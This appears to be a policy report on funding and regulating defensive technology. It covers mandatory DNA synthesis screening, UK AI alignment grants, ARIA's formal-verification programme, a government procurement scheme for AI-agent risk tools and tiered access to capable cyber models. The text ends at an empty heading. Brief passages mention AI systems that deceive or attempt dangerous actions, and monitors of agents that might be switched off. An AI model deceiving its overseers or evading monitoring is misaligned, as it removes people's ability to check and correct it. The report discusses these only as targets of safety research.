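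Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Its members have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US Department of Health and Human Services has also issued voluntary guidance, most recently its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Even so, experts estimate that about 20 per cent of orders go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report that argues for compulsory screening.

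That estimate may make coverage look better than it is. If a few large companies screen and dozens of small ones do not, most orders will be screened even though most companies do no screening. The share of companies that screen matters more for security, because an attacker can choose where to buy. IFP's goal for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers.

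### Federal grants as a lever

The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) turned this voluntary practice into a condition of federal funding. Researchers with government life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers could still choose not to screen, but they would lose those customers.

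A funding condition gives a supplier a financial reason to screen when losing its federally funded customers would cost more than screening. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $1 million a year, and screening would cost it $100,000 a year. If federally funded laboratories provide 30 per cent of its profit, refusing to screen would cost it $300,000, so it screens. If they provide only 5 per cent, refusing would cost $50,000, and the supplier does better to give up those customers. The condition therefore puts strong pressure on suppliers that depend on American universities but little on those that sell mainly to private companies.

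A funding condition can also reach suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had begun using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. But by January 2026 only one Chinese gene synthesis company had declared that it followed the US framework, according to Hovde and colleagues, although others belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

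The 2024 framework relied on suppliers' declarations that they complied. A supplier such as Eurofins Genomics could publish a statement like its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offered a sample form. This required little paperwork, but IFP reports that later tests found some companies that claimed to screen did not screen well enough. Researchers could not tell which suppliers screened better, so a supplier gained few extra sales by paying for better screening.

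It is also unclear how much screening the framework added. IFP credits it with increasing adoption in the United States and abroad, but gives only one specific example, the German supplier. Many of the largest companies had already been screening for years. A count of the suppliers that screened before and after the condition took effect would be better evidence.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

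In an executive order on 5 May 2025, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also addressed screening, and IFP says the plan helped bring the subject into mainstream policy. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

Meanwhile, a change to the old rules was due to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the government had promised guidance on applying this standard but had not issued it by 2 October. About three weeks after the standard was due, the White House replaced the framework. A supplier that had delayed investing in a new system would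 have looked prudent, whereas a policy meant to create demand should encourage suppliers to invest.

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, issued on 5 November 2026, keeps the funding condition but adds checks and penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from a certified "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

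NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send test orders to see how suppliers respond. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They may run only jobs that a verified tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

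*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*, collects reactions from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the change, and expected it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Screening cannot prevent every misuse, because it has technical gaps and some ways of making a dangerous pathogen do not require synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University therefore sees it as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

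### Extending the rule to every buyer

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A supplier that has already installed a verified tool may well use it for all customers, since the extra cost is small and running two systems is awkward. A supplier with only private customers does not have these reasons to screen. NTI concludes that a funding condition can narrow the gap between careful and careless companies but not close it.

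The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The most detailed current proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

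| | 2026 policy | S. 3741, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Who writes the rules | NIST | The Commerce Department, with technical support from NIST |
| How officials check | NIST verifies screening tools and tests suppliers | Audits, including test orders at random intervals |
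| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company |
| Review of the rules | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The bill counts foreign companies as suppliers if they sell to American customers. It would therefore extend the pressure that grants already put on the German supplier to private sales. Enforcement would be harder abroad, because a US court may struggle to collect damages from a company with no American offices.

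Representatives introduced a counterpart bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and a public letter from scientists and technology executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked Congress for one.

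A more modest bill in the U.S. House, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would support NIST's work on screening. As introduced, it authorised $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030, according to congress.wiki. A revised version was on the House schedule in July 2026. The bill could ease the funding shortage that worries Endy if Congress then appropriated the money.

California's Assembly Bill 1864 would require screening in the state. Gammack welcomes the bill but would prefer a national law, and warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

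Other governments are also moving toward mandatory screening. IFP reports that the UK's biological security strategy makes it a priority, that New Zealand has introduced legislation, and that the EU's Biotech Act includes screening even though most of that package reduces regulation. In June 2026, however, IFP said governments had not yet put these mandates into practice.

### How much coverage is enough

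The usual objection to a national mandate is that an attacker can buy from a company in another country. IFP replies that screening can work without covering everyone, because it also deters attackers and leaves records that help the police. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars had the transmitter.

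The comparison with car transmitters fits IFP's modelling badly. IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who may give up, meet a supplier that screens, or attract police attention. In the model, screening by a small minority of suppliers reduces risk very little. The benefits rise quickly only above 50 to 60 per cent coverage, which is why IFP aims for 80 per cent. A car thief who steals every week will eventually take a car with a transmitter, but someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once.

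Reaching 80 per cent would take more than an American law. Of the roughly 200 gene synthesis suppliers in the world, 25 per cent are in the United States, 33 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the EU. If all three required screening and every supplier there complied, 69 per cent of suppliers would be screening. To reach 80 per cent, more than a third of the remaining suppliers would also have to screen, whether because their own governments required it or because they wanted American customers.

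The quality of screening matters as well as the number of companies that do it. If 80 per cent of companies screen and each catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, a single dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen company has a 72 per cent chance of being caught. If each catches only half, the chance falls to 40 per cent. A mandate that leads many companies to install poor tools could therefore do less good than one that covers fewer companies but requires proper testing of their screening.

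IFP also objects to public lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers can read them too. This is a disadvantage of a funding condition, since researchers need to know where they are allowed to buy. A national mandate avoids most of the problem, because everyone can assume any supplier in the country may be screening.

The benefits could still be large compared with the cost. Analyses by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would produce £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent and a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. Nobody can measure how much screening reduces the chance of a pandemic, so the benefits are partly guesswork. But they could be 70 per cent lower than estimated and still slightly exceed the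 costs.

### How a rule shapes the tools

Suppliers can already choose from several screening tools. Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN sell them, and some vendors will take over both sequence and customer checks. SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offer free tools. Suppliers can run the IBBIS tool, the open-source Common Mechanism, on their own computers. Fourth Eon Bio, which Sentinel Bio has funded, uses AI to predict whether a sequence could have a dangerous function.

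Demand for screening tools depends heavily on the rules. Hovde and colleagues interviewed researchers who were testing new screening methods and wanted to turn them into businesses. Several said that uncertainty about future requirements made it harder to raise money and find partners. For them, a mandate works somewhat like a purchase promise, because it guarantees that suppliers will need a screening tool, though not that any will choose theirs. Free tools keep costs down for suppliers but make the market even less attractive to new companies, which must then offer something clearly better than the free product.

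How officials write the standard affects whether better tools can earn more. If they required every supplier to compare orders with a particular list using a particular algorithm, suppliers would know what to do and inspectors could easily check compliance. However, a developer with a more accurate algorithm could not sell it to suppliers for this purpose until officials changed the rule.

A performance standard instead specifies the required result and leaves the method open. It might require a tool to flag at least 99 per cent of dangerous sequences in a hidden test, and no more than 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It needs both limits because a tool that flagged every order would meet the first but make the supplier's work impossible.

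Developers would then have a reason to go beyond the minimum. Suppose a supplier handles 100,000 harmless orders a year and spends $30 investigating each false alarm. A tool that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of these orders would lead to 500 investigations, costing $15,000, while one that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent would lead to 100, costing $3,000. If both catch the same share of dangerous sequences, the supplier should be willing to pay up to $12,000 a year more for the better tool. These numbers are invented, but Hovde and colleagues identify human review as a major cost that newer tools can reduce.

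Compliance with a performance standard is harder to test. Suppose a supplier misses 10 per cent of dangerous orders. Five independent test orders would reveal a miss only 41 per cent of the time, while 20 would do so 88 per cent of the time. NIST would need to repeat this for many suppliers, with new tests each time. A simple method rule is cheaper to enforce. If NIST cannot afford proper testing, a performance standard may amount to little more than the old self-declarations.

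Officials also have to decide which sequences count as dangerous. IFP says no government has yet defined this in enough detail, so different suppliers use different databases. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, tool developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and offers this classification as a basis for regulation. IBBIS and another research consortium are preparing a minimum standard for customer checks.

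The 2026 policy and S. 3741 both combine a government list with practical tests. This is probably the best arrangement, provided the list is a minimum and the tests include sequences not on it. Otherwise developers will build tools that detect the listed sequences well but detect few others.

### Keeping the standard current

A screening rule can become outdated, like the specification in a purchase promise. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio write that recent technical advances have already forced them to change their strategy. They remain optimistic about screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it became much less reliable. A regulator whose duties are written into law cannot change its priorities so easily.

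S. 3741 is meant to address this by requiring a review at least every two years and a fast procedure for provisionally adding sequences to the list. It would also have NIST develop models that predict what a sequence does. These provisions answer the objection in theory, but the government took 15 months longer than planned to replace the 2024 framework, and NIST's duties under the new policy depend on available funding. A deadline in law would be harder to ignore than one in an executive order, but agencies would still need funding for the staff to meet it.

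Reviews can also be too frequent. Suppliers have to test and install new software after each change, and tool developers need time to recover what they spent on the last version. Officials could reduce this burden by updating the list and the hidden tests often but keeping the basic requirements fixed for several years. Suppliers would then receive most changes as routine software updates.

### The burden on small suppliers

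Small suppliers have fewer orders to cover the fixed costs of compliance. If record-keeping, staff training and audits cost $100,000 a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $1 million. Large companies might therefore support a mandate partly because it would hurt smaller rivals. Hopkins lists this kind of regulatory capture among the main policy challenges.

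Hovde and colleagues find the concern largely unpersuasive. Four companies already control much of the bulk market, mainly because manufacturing at scale is cheaper, and smaller companies specialise in long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a minor expense. Many small suppliers also work closely with their customers on each design, so they already know who is buying and why. In nearly all of Hovde and colleagues' interviews, suppliers and scientists said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. A clear rule would reduce that uncertainty for everyone.

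The interviews do not settle the matter, because the interviewees included companies and scientists who had publicly supported a mandate. Free software such as the Common Mechanism also helps only with the cheaper part of screening, since a start-up still has to pay somebody to investigate flagged orders.

Public money could help most with that work. S. 3741 would offer technical assistance to suppliers with ambiguous results, allow faster checks for universities and other established institutions, and exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening. Hovde and colleagues suggest giving approved screening organisations a secure list of institutions already registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that suppliers don't have to investigate them again. IFP proposes letting researchers prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with every supplier. A researcher who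 buys from three companies now has to pass three checks, which cost about $42 in total if human reviewers do them all.

A shared credential would also help new suppliers compete, because they could accept customers whom others had already checked. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* proposed a similar approach for screening as a whole, with a low-cost international system open to new companies. The government would have to protect the credential system carefully, since a stolen or wrongly issued credential would work with every participating supplier.

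## Research grants and first contracts for AI safety and security in the United Kingdom

A rule on DNA screening can work because officials can describe, at least roughly, what a screening tool must do. For much of AI safety, nobody can yet describe what the tools must do. The UK government funds research on this problem through grants, and since August 2026 it has also offered British AI companies contracts that make it their first customer.

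### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project. It pays for research on how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do.

The fund started with £15 million. By February 2026, when the AI Security Institute announced the first grants, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), philanthropists, and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contribute. Some of the support is computing time. AWS was to provide up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that channels up to $1 million to Canadian projects.

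The first round funded sixty projects, with an average grant of about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The money can cover salaries and research costs. Recipients can also get more computing power than most universities could afford, and discuss ideas with an alignment researcher at the institute. The fund invites people who have never worked on AI safety, such as economists and mathematicians, who may find that advice as useful as the money.

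More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. Each first wrote up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on what it would deliver. The AI Security Institute judged these short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The timetable in the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave each shortlisted team four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", after which a panel independent of the sponsors would assess it.

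About one in 13 applicants won a grant, compared with three in five of those shortlisted. The institute therefore rejected most applicants on the short form, which the timetable allowed only a week to assess. It may have taken longer once it saw how many people had applied. It had aimed to notify applicants by 19 November 2025 and announced the winners on 20 February 2026.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act in the world as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They are investigating, among other things, whether developers could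 make AI systems safer by choosing what the systems remember and forget. A third grant supports physicists at Stanford University who want to make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

These projects are too new to judge, but the institute will ask each team for a final report on its findings and impact. In February it said that applications for another round of the fund would open in the summer. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, reports that the autumn Budget gave the institute another £120 million, so money may not be the obstacle for long. However, any researchers who spent the spring preparing applications may hesitate to do so again.

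### Safeguarded AI changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, has budgeted £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme supports formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a written specification.

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those that testing cannot reach. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, so a firewall proven to follow its rules will still admit an intruder if the rules allow it.

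Experts can already verify software this way, but the work is slow and expensive. ARIA wants AI agents to do much of it. In the original programme, one team of researchers would build the mathematical tools, another would develop specialised AI that could use them, and others would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the competition for the second part shortly before applications closed. The winning team would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, according to the *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities without public money, and that he would probably have rejected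 every applicant. A colleague asked why they did not stop the competition, and ARIA's chief executive agreed to stop it.

ARIA made this decision because it had come to believe that the work it planned to fund would happen anyway. It kept the money for the tools, which companies had less reason to build. The decision presumably wasted weeks of work by teams whose applications nobody would read. But if ARIA had carried on, it would have paid a team for two years to compete with far richer companies.

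The third part changed too. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, but now considers that assumption false. It cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems and moved the money towards cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. In one of these, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now testing its models with industrial partners.

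Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. DARPA showed about a decade ago that verified software could be meaningfully secure.

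ARIA is still building and testing the tools, so there is no evidence yet that they make any real system safer. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on the published tools and examples, and considers this a benefit because the models will get better at writing proofs. The models may well also get better at mathematics and programming in general, which would help people who build dangerous systems as well as those who defend against them.

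### Why early research suits grants

A government that pays only for results must first define the result it wants. If it offered £50 million for a method that makes advanced AI reliably follow instructions, the judges would have to decide whether an entry would still work on models that do not exist yet. A grant committee has the easier task of deciding whether an idea is promising enough to justify a £450,000 grant.

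Research at this stage also has no obvious customer. Bergemann and Morris may produce a theory that other people use for decades without paying for it, so it would be hard to build a business on the work, and this is a good reason to fund it publicly. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) makes the same distinction for the United States. He argues that companies will fix a chatbot that annoys customers but are likely to neglect costly basic research and the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable.

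Kraprayoon recommends choosing the funding instrument by how mature the technology is. He would use quick grants for basic research and reserve advance market commitments for products with clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large AI models. As evidence for quick grants, he cites an earlier US scheme in which more than 10 per cent of projects led to transformative results. A government that uses such grants has to accept that most projects may not. If three of the Alignment Project's 60 grants led to a method that developers adopted, each success would have cost £9 million. That would be cheap if the method prevented even one serious accident, but each of the other 57 grants would look like a waste on its own.

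Grants also let a funder change its plans. ARIA could abandon a competition quickly because it had not yet made any commitments. If it had signed a binding offer to buy specialised AI in 2028, it might have had to pay for an obsolete product.

The weakness of a grant is that it pays researchers for effort rather than results. The Alignment Project limits this by paying monthly in arrears, after teams report on agreed milestones, though in exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. This protects the fund if a team stops work, but much less if a team meets every milestone on an idea that was never going to succeed.

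### The government as first customer

The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme is for technology that has left the laboratory but has no proven customer. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs it, also invests in British AI companies and gives them access to public supercomputers. The scheme opened four competitions on 31 August 2026 with up to £100 million. The autumn Budget added £80 million, bringing the total to £180 million by December.

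Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). A company develops its technology for a particular public body and tests it there in real working conditions. Sovereign AI's staff, the departments involved and independent experts choose the winners against published criteria, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

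Ordinary public contracts often exclude small companies by requiring a minimum turnover or cash reserve. The scheme has no such requirement, and it can pay a company upfront if cash-flow problems would otherwise keep it out. For example, a start-up that spends £100,000 a month and is paid every three months in arrears needs at least £300,000 of its own before the first payment arrives. Paying that amount upfront solves the problem, but the department may lose most of the money if the company collapses in the first week.

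Testing in a public body shows a company how its tool performs in real conditions, which is knowledge it cannot easily buy. A tool that works on clean sample data may fail in a hospital with three incompatible record systems and staff who share a login. Testing there lets the company find such problems early, and the hospital learns what to ask for when it later writes a specification.

The company also keeps the intellectual property it creates and may sell the product to anyone. Under the plan officials published in April 2026, which Stotles' *Request for Information* (2026) reproduces, the government would keep the right to use what it had paid for but take no share of the profits. This should make the contract cheaper, because a company that expects to sell to banks as well as the government can accept a lower price than one that has to recover all its costs from a single customer.

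Under this arrangement, a British company can charge whatever it likes for a security tool that taxpayers helped to develop, and a small charity or local council may not be able to afford it. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, had to publish their systems.

### The challenge on AI agents

The competition from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on protecting computer systems, fits the definition of defensive technology best of the four. The other three concern health service productivity, AI for the armed forces and cheaper computing.

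The centre wants a way for an organisation's head of security to judge the risk of a specific AI agent in a specific setting, ideally automatically. This is more useful than a general safety score because an agent that can do limited damage reading a hospital's appointment list could kill someone if it had permission to change prescriptions. Companies can instead propose ways to reduce the risk through system design, monitoring or limits on what the agent may do. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists both options and the government's preference for solutions that can spread widely, such as those built on open-source frameworks. This preference partly addresses the concern about price.

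The centre can describe what worries security staff, but it cannot yet specify what a product should measure or how accurately. A first-customer contract therefore suits the centre better than a promise to buy.

The centre also wants the products to support the rapid adoption of agents, which could work against caution. A tool that rates most agents as safe pleases the managers who have to approve them, because it makes adoption easier than a tool that finds real problems. If the public body judges a trial mainly by how many agents it deploys, it could choose a tool that misses those problems. Planting faults in some of the agents, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did with its software, would guard against this.

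### The first two contracts

On 2 December 2026 the government announced the first winners, Arondite and Doubleword, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Their two contracts total £5.1 million, less than 3 per cent of the scheme's budget. Neither contract came from the National Cyber Security Centre's challenge. The next round was due to open on 7 December.

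Arondite will receive £3.1 million to extend Cobalt, software that the Royal Navy and other British forces already use to coordinate missions. The new version should let the Ministry of Defence replace one AI model with another without rebuilding the systems underneath. This reduces the danger that a single supplier could cut off the armed forces or raise its prices. Cobalt is not defensive technology in the sense used here, because it helps those forces attack as well as defend. In its title, the Cabinet Office uses "defence" to mean the military.

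Under an 18-month, £2 million contract, Doubleword will host openly available AI models on computers in Britain for government use. Its co-founder Meryem Arik calls this "His Majesty's Token Service", after tokens, the small units of text that models process. The company aims to halve the cost of each token of output. Cheaper AI could help defenders indirectly. If a monitor that checks an agent's work adds 40 pence to every pound the agent costs to run, a department might switch it off to save money, but would be less likely to at 20 pence. However, the saving applies to other uses of AI too, and attackers will also benefit if the method spreads.

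Both contracts may be good purchases, but they do little to shift the balance between attack and defence. The £180 million should not count as spending on defensive technology, which should include only what the government awards under the agents challenge and any later challenges like it.

### What similar American schemes achieved

Nobody has yet had time to evaluate the British schemes. The best evidence on comparable ones comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies spend part of their research budgets on small companies.

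In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied the US Department of Energy's awards to companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were probably much alike, so any later difference between them is likely to come from the award. Howell found that a first-stage award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent. It also increased patenting and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies that were short of money.

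On these figures, 100 awards costing $15 million would lead to about nine more companies with private investors, or roughly $1.7 million per additional company. Howell concluded that the awards helped mainly by paying for prototypes, rather than by impressing investors. The second-stage awards, worth about $1 million, had no detectable effect on venture capital. She suggested moving money from these into a larger number of small early awards.

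Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong used the same method on the US Air Force in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). In its conventional competitions, the Air Force described the technology it wanted and invited companies to develop it. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of winning a later military contract outside the programme by about 7.5 points. Winning a conventional competition raised neither chance, and mainly made the company more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

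Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted younger companies that had not worked for the military before. The economists also present evidence that openness itself helped. An official who specifies a product in detail may describe something that only the Air Force would buy, however well a company makes it.

The Sovereign AI competitions fall between the two types. The National Cyber Security Centre names a problem and lets companies choose the method, which is much closer to the open model than a detailed specification would be. The size of the contracts is less encouraging, because at £1 million to £3 million, most will resemble the American second-stage awards that did not help companies raise venture capital. For the price of one £3 million contract, the scheme could fund 12 companies at its minimum of £250,000 and then continue with the best two or three. The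 argument for larger contracts is that a trial in a working hospital costs more than a bench prototype.

Neither study measured safety. Venture capital and military contracts are useful evidence that someone values a company's security tool, but they do not show that the tool stopped an attack. The results also apply mostly to companies near the cut-off, and an outstanding applicant might have found investors without an award.

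### British companies or the best tool

The procurement scheme is open only to start-ups and smaller companies that are registered in the UK and develop their AI there. If the best tool for monitoring agents comes from a company in Toronto, a British hospital cannot get it through the scheme. For example, if the Canadian tool missed 3 per cent of dangerous actions and the British one missed 10 per cent, a hospital using the British tool would miss 70 more of every 1,000 dangerous actions.

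Ministers reply that Britain loses too many promising companies. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* cites a report in which one in three AI start-ups said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. A country that depends entirely on foreign suppliers may also find itself without protection in a dispute. This argument is reasonable for some security tools, but weaker for software that several friendly countries sell or that anybody can download.

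techUK supports the scheme but wants it to judge companies by what they build, employ and invest in the UK, under the slogan "British outcomes, not British origins". That would let in a foreign company willing to open a laboratory in Leeds. The hospital would gain more from a clear separation between development and purchase. The scheme pays only for a demonstration, so the government can reserve that stage for British companies and then let anyone compete to supply the finished product. The British company would start with the advantage of a year's experience in the hospital, and if it still lost, the hospital would have the better tool.

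The Alignment Project has no such restriction. Its first grants went to teams in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This is the right choice for basic research, because Britain can use a published theorem no matter where it was proved.

### From trial to purchase

A successful trial does not oblige anyone to buy the product. The April plan described the output as proof that an idea works, with a "clear route" to customers, rather than a finished commercial product. A hospital may be pleased with a trial that Sovereign AI paid for but be unable to fund the licence from its own budget that year. The start-up will meanwhile have hired engineers to support a customer that no longer brings in revenue.

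The Air Force results suggest that this problem is real but manageable. Open awards raised a company's chance of winning a military contract by 7.5 percentage points, so for most winners the award made no difference on this measure. Arondite is well placed because it already sells to the Royal Navy. Companies with no public-sector customers, which the scheme is mainly meant to help, face a longer wait.

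The British government has begun to work on this gap in cybersecurity. In its *Invitation to Tender*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sought a contractor to run a programme in 2027–28 that would take smaller companies' security products from an agreed public-sector problem to a sale. It is too early to say whether public bodies will buy anything through it.

Sovereign AI could also deal with the problem in its own contracts. Before a trial starts, the public body could agree to pay for the first year's licence if the product meets stated targets. With a £2 million development contract and a £200,000 licence, the promise would add at most 10 per cent to the cost. It would also test whether the public body wants the product enough to pay for it, much as the buyer's share of the price can under an advance market commitment.

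### Company money in safety research

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS have also contributed. These companies build or sell the systems that the research is meant to make safe. Under the fund's guidance, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour research that makes its products easier to sell over research that might show they are too dangerous to release. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the fund's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

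Donors could influence research without anyone acting in bad faith. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid topics that would embarrass a donor, and those who rely on a company's models and computing credits can study only what the company lets them see.

The first awards do not look as if AI companies have captured the fund. One went to Bengio's LawZero, which is designing its system as an alternative to the autonomous agents that AI companies are racing to build and that Bengio has long warned about. The fund has more than a dozen backers, so no single company controls it, and the institute leads the process. Academics also need the newest models for some of this research, and only the companies can provide access. But LawZero's grant does present a possible conflict of interest, since Bengio sits on the same advisory board as Kolter. Bengio may have had no part in the decision,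 and the institute could settle the matter by publishing who scored which applications and who stood aside.

The institute could also accept company money only for a common pool and give donors no right to score proposals. A donor that cared mainly about the research would probably still give. If OpenAI withdrew, the institute could replace its £5.6 million with less than 5 per cent of the £120 million it received in the autumn Budget. The companies' models and computing power would be much harder to replace, so the institute has more reason to compromise over those than over cash.

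## Helping defenders get powerful AI models and tools early

People who defend computer networks depend on AI companies for the newest models, just as the Alignment Project's researchers do. Under a strategy called differential access, a company gives defenders a capable model earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. A government can help by testing the model, advising on who should receive it and covering the cost for defenders who can't afford it.

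### Choosing how much access to give

The restrictions a developer places on a model should depend on what the model can do. If it has limited hacking ability, the developer can promote access by releasing it openly and offering defenders discounts or training. For a more capable model, the developer can manage access in tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get the model with almost no safeguards, a small security firm might get a version that will demonstrate a flaw but not plan an attack, and the public might get one that refuses both. For the most dangerous models, the developer can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders under close monitoring. It can also keep the model to itself and share only the results, for example by simulating an attack on a power company and sending it a list of its weaknesses.

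The developer first has to measure the model's skills. The UK's AI Security Institute has a scale that runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another should be treated as a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders, considering how much harm a successful attack on each one would do, and how well each could use the model and protect it from theft.

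These considerations often conflict. A water utility may be vital to its town but employ nobody who could run such a model safely. One solution is to give the model to software makers and security firms, whose work protects many other organisations, including the utility.

Refusing everyone access is also risky, because criminals or a hostile state may steal the model or build one like it, and defenders would then face its abilities without having used them.

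### Anthropic's restricted release

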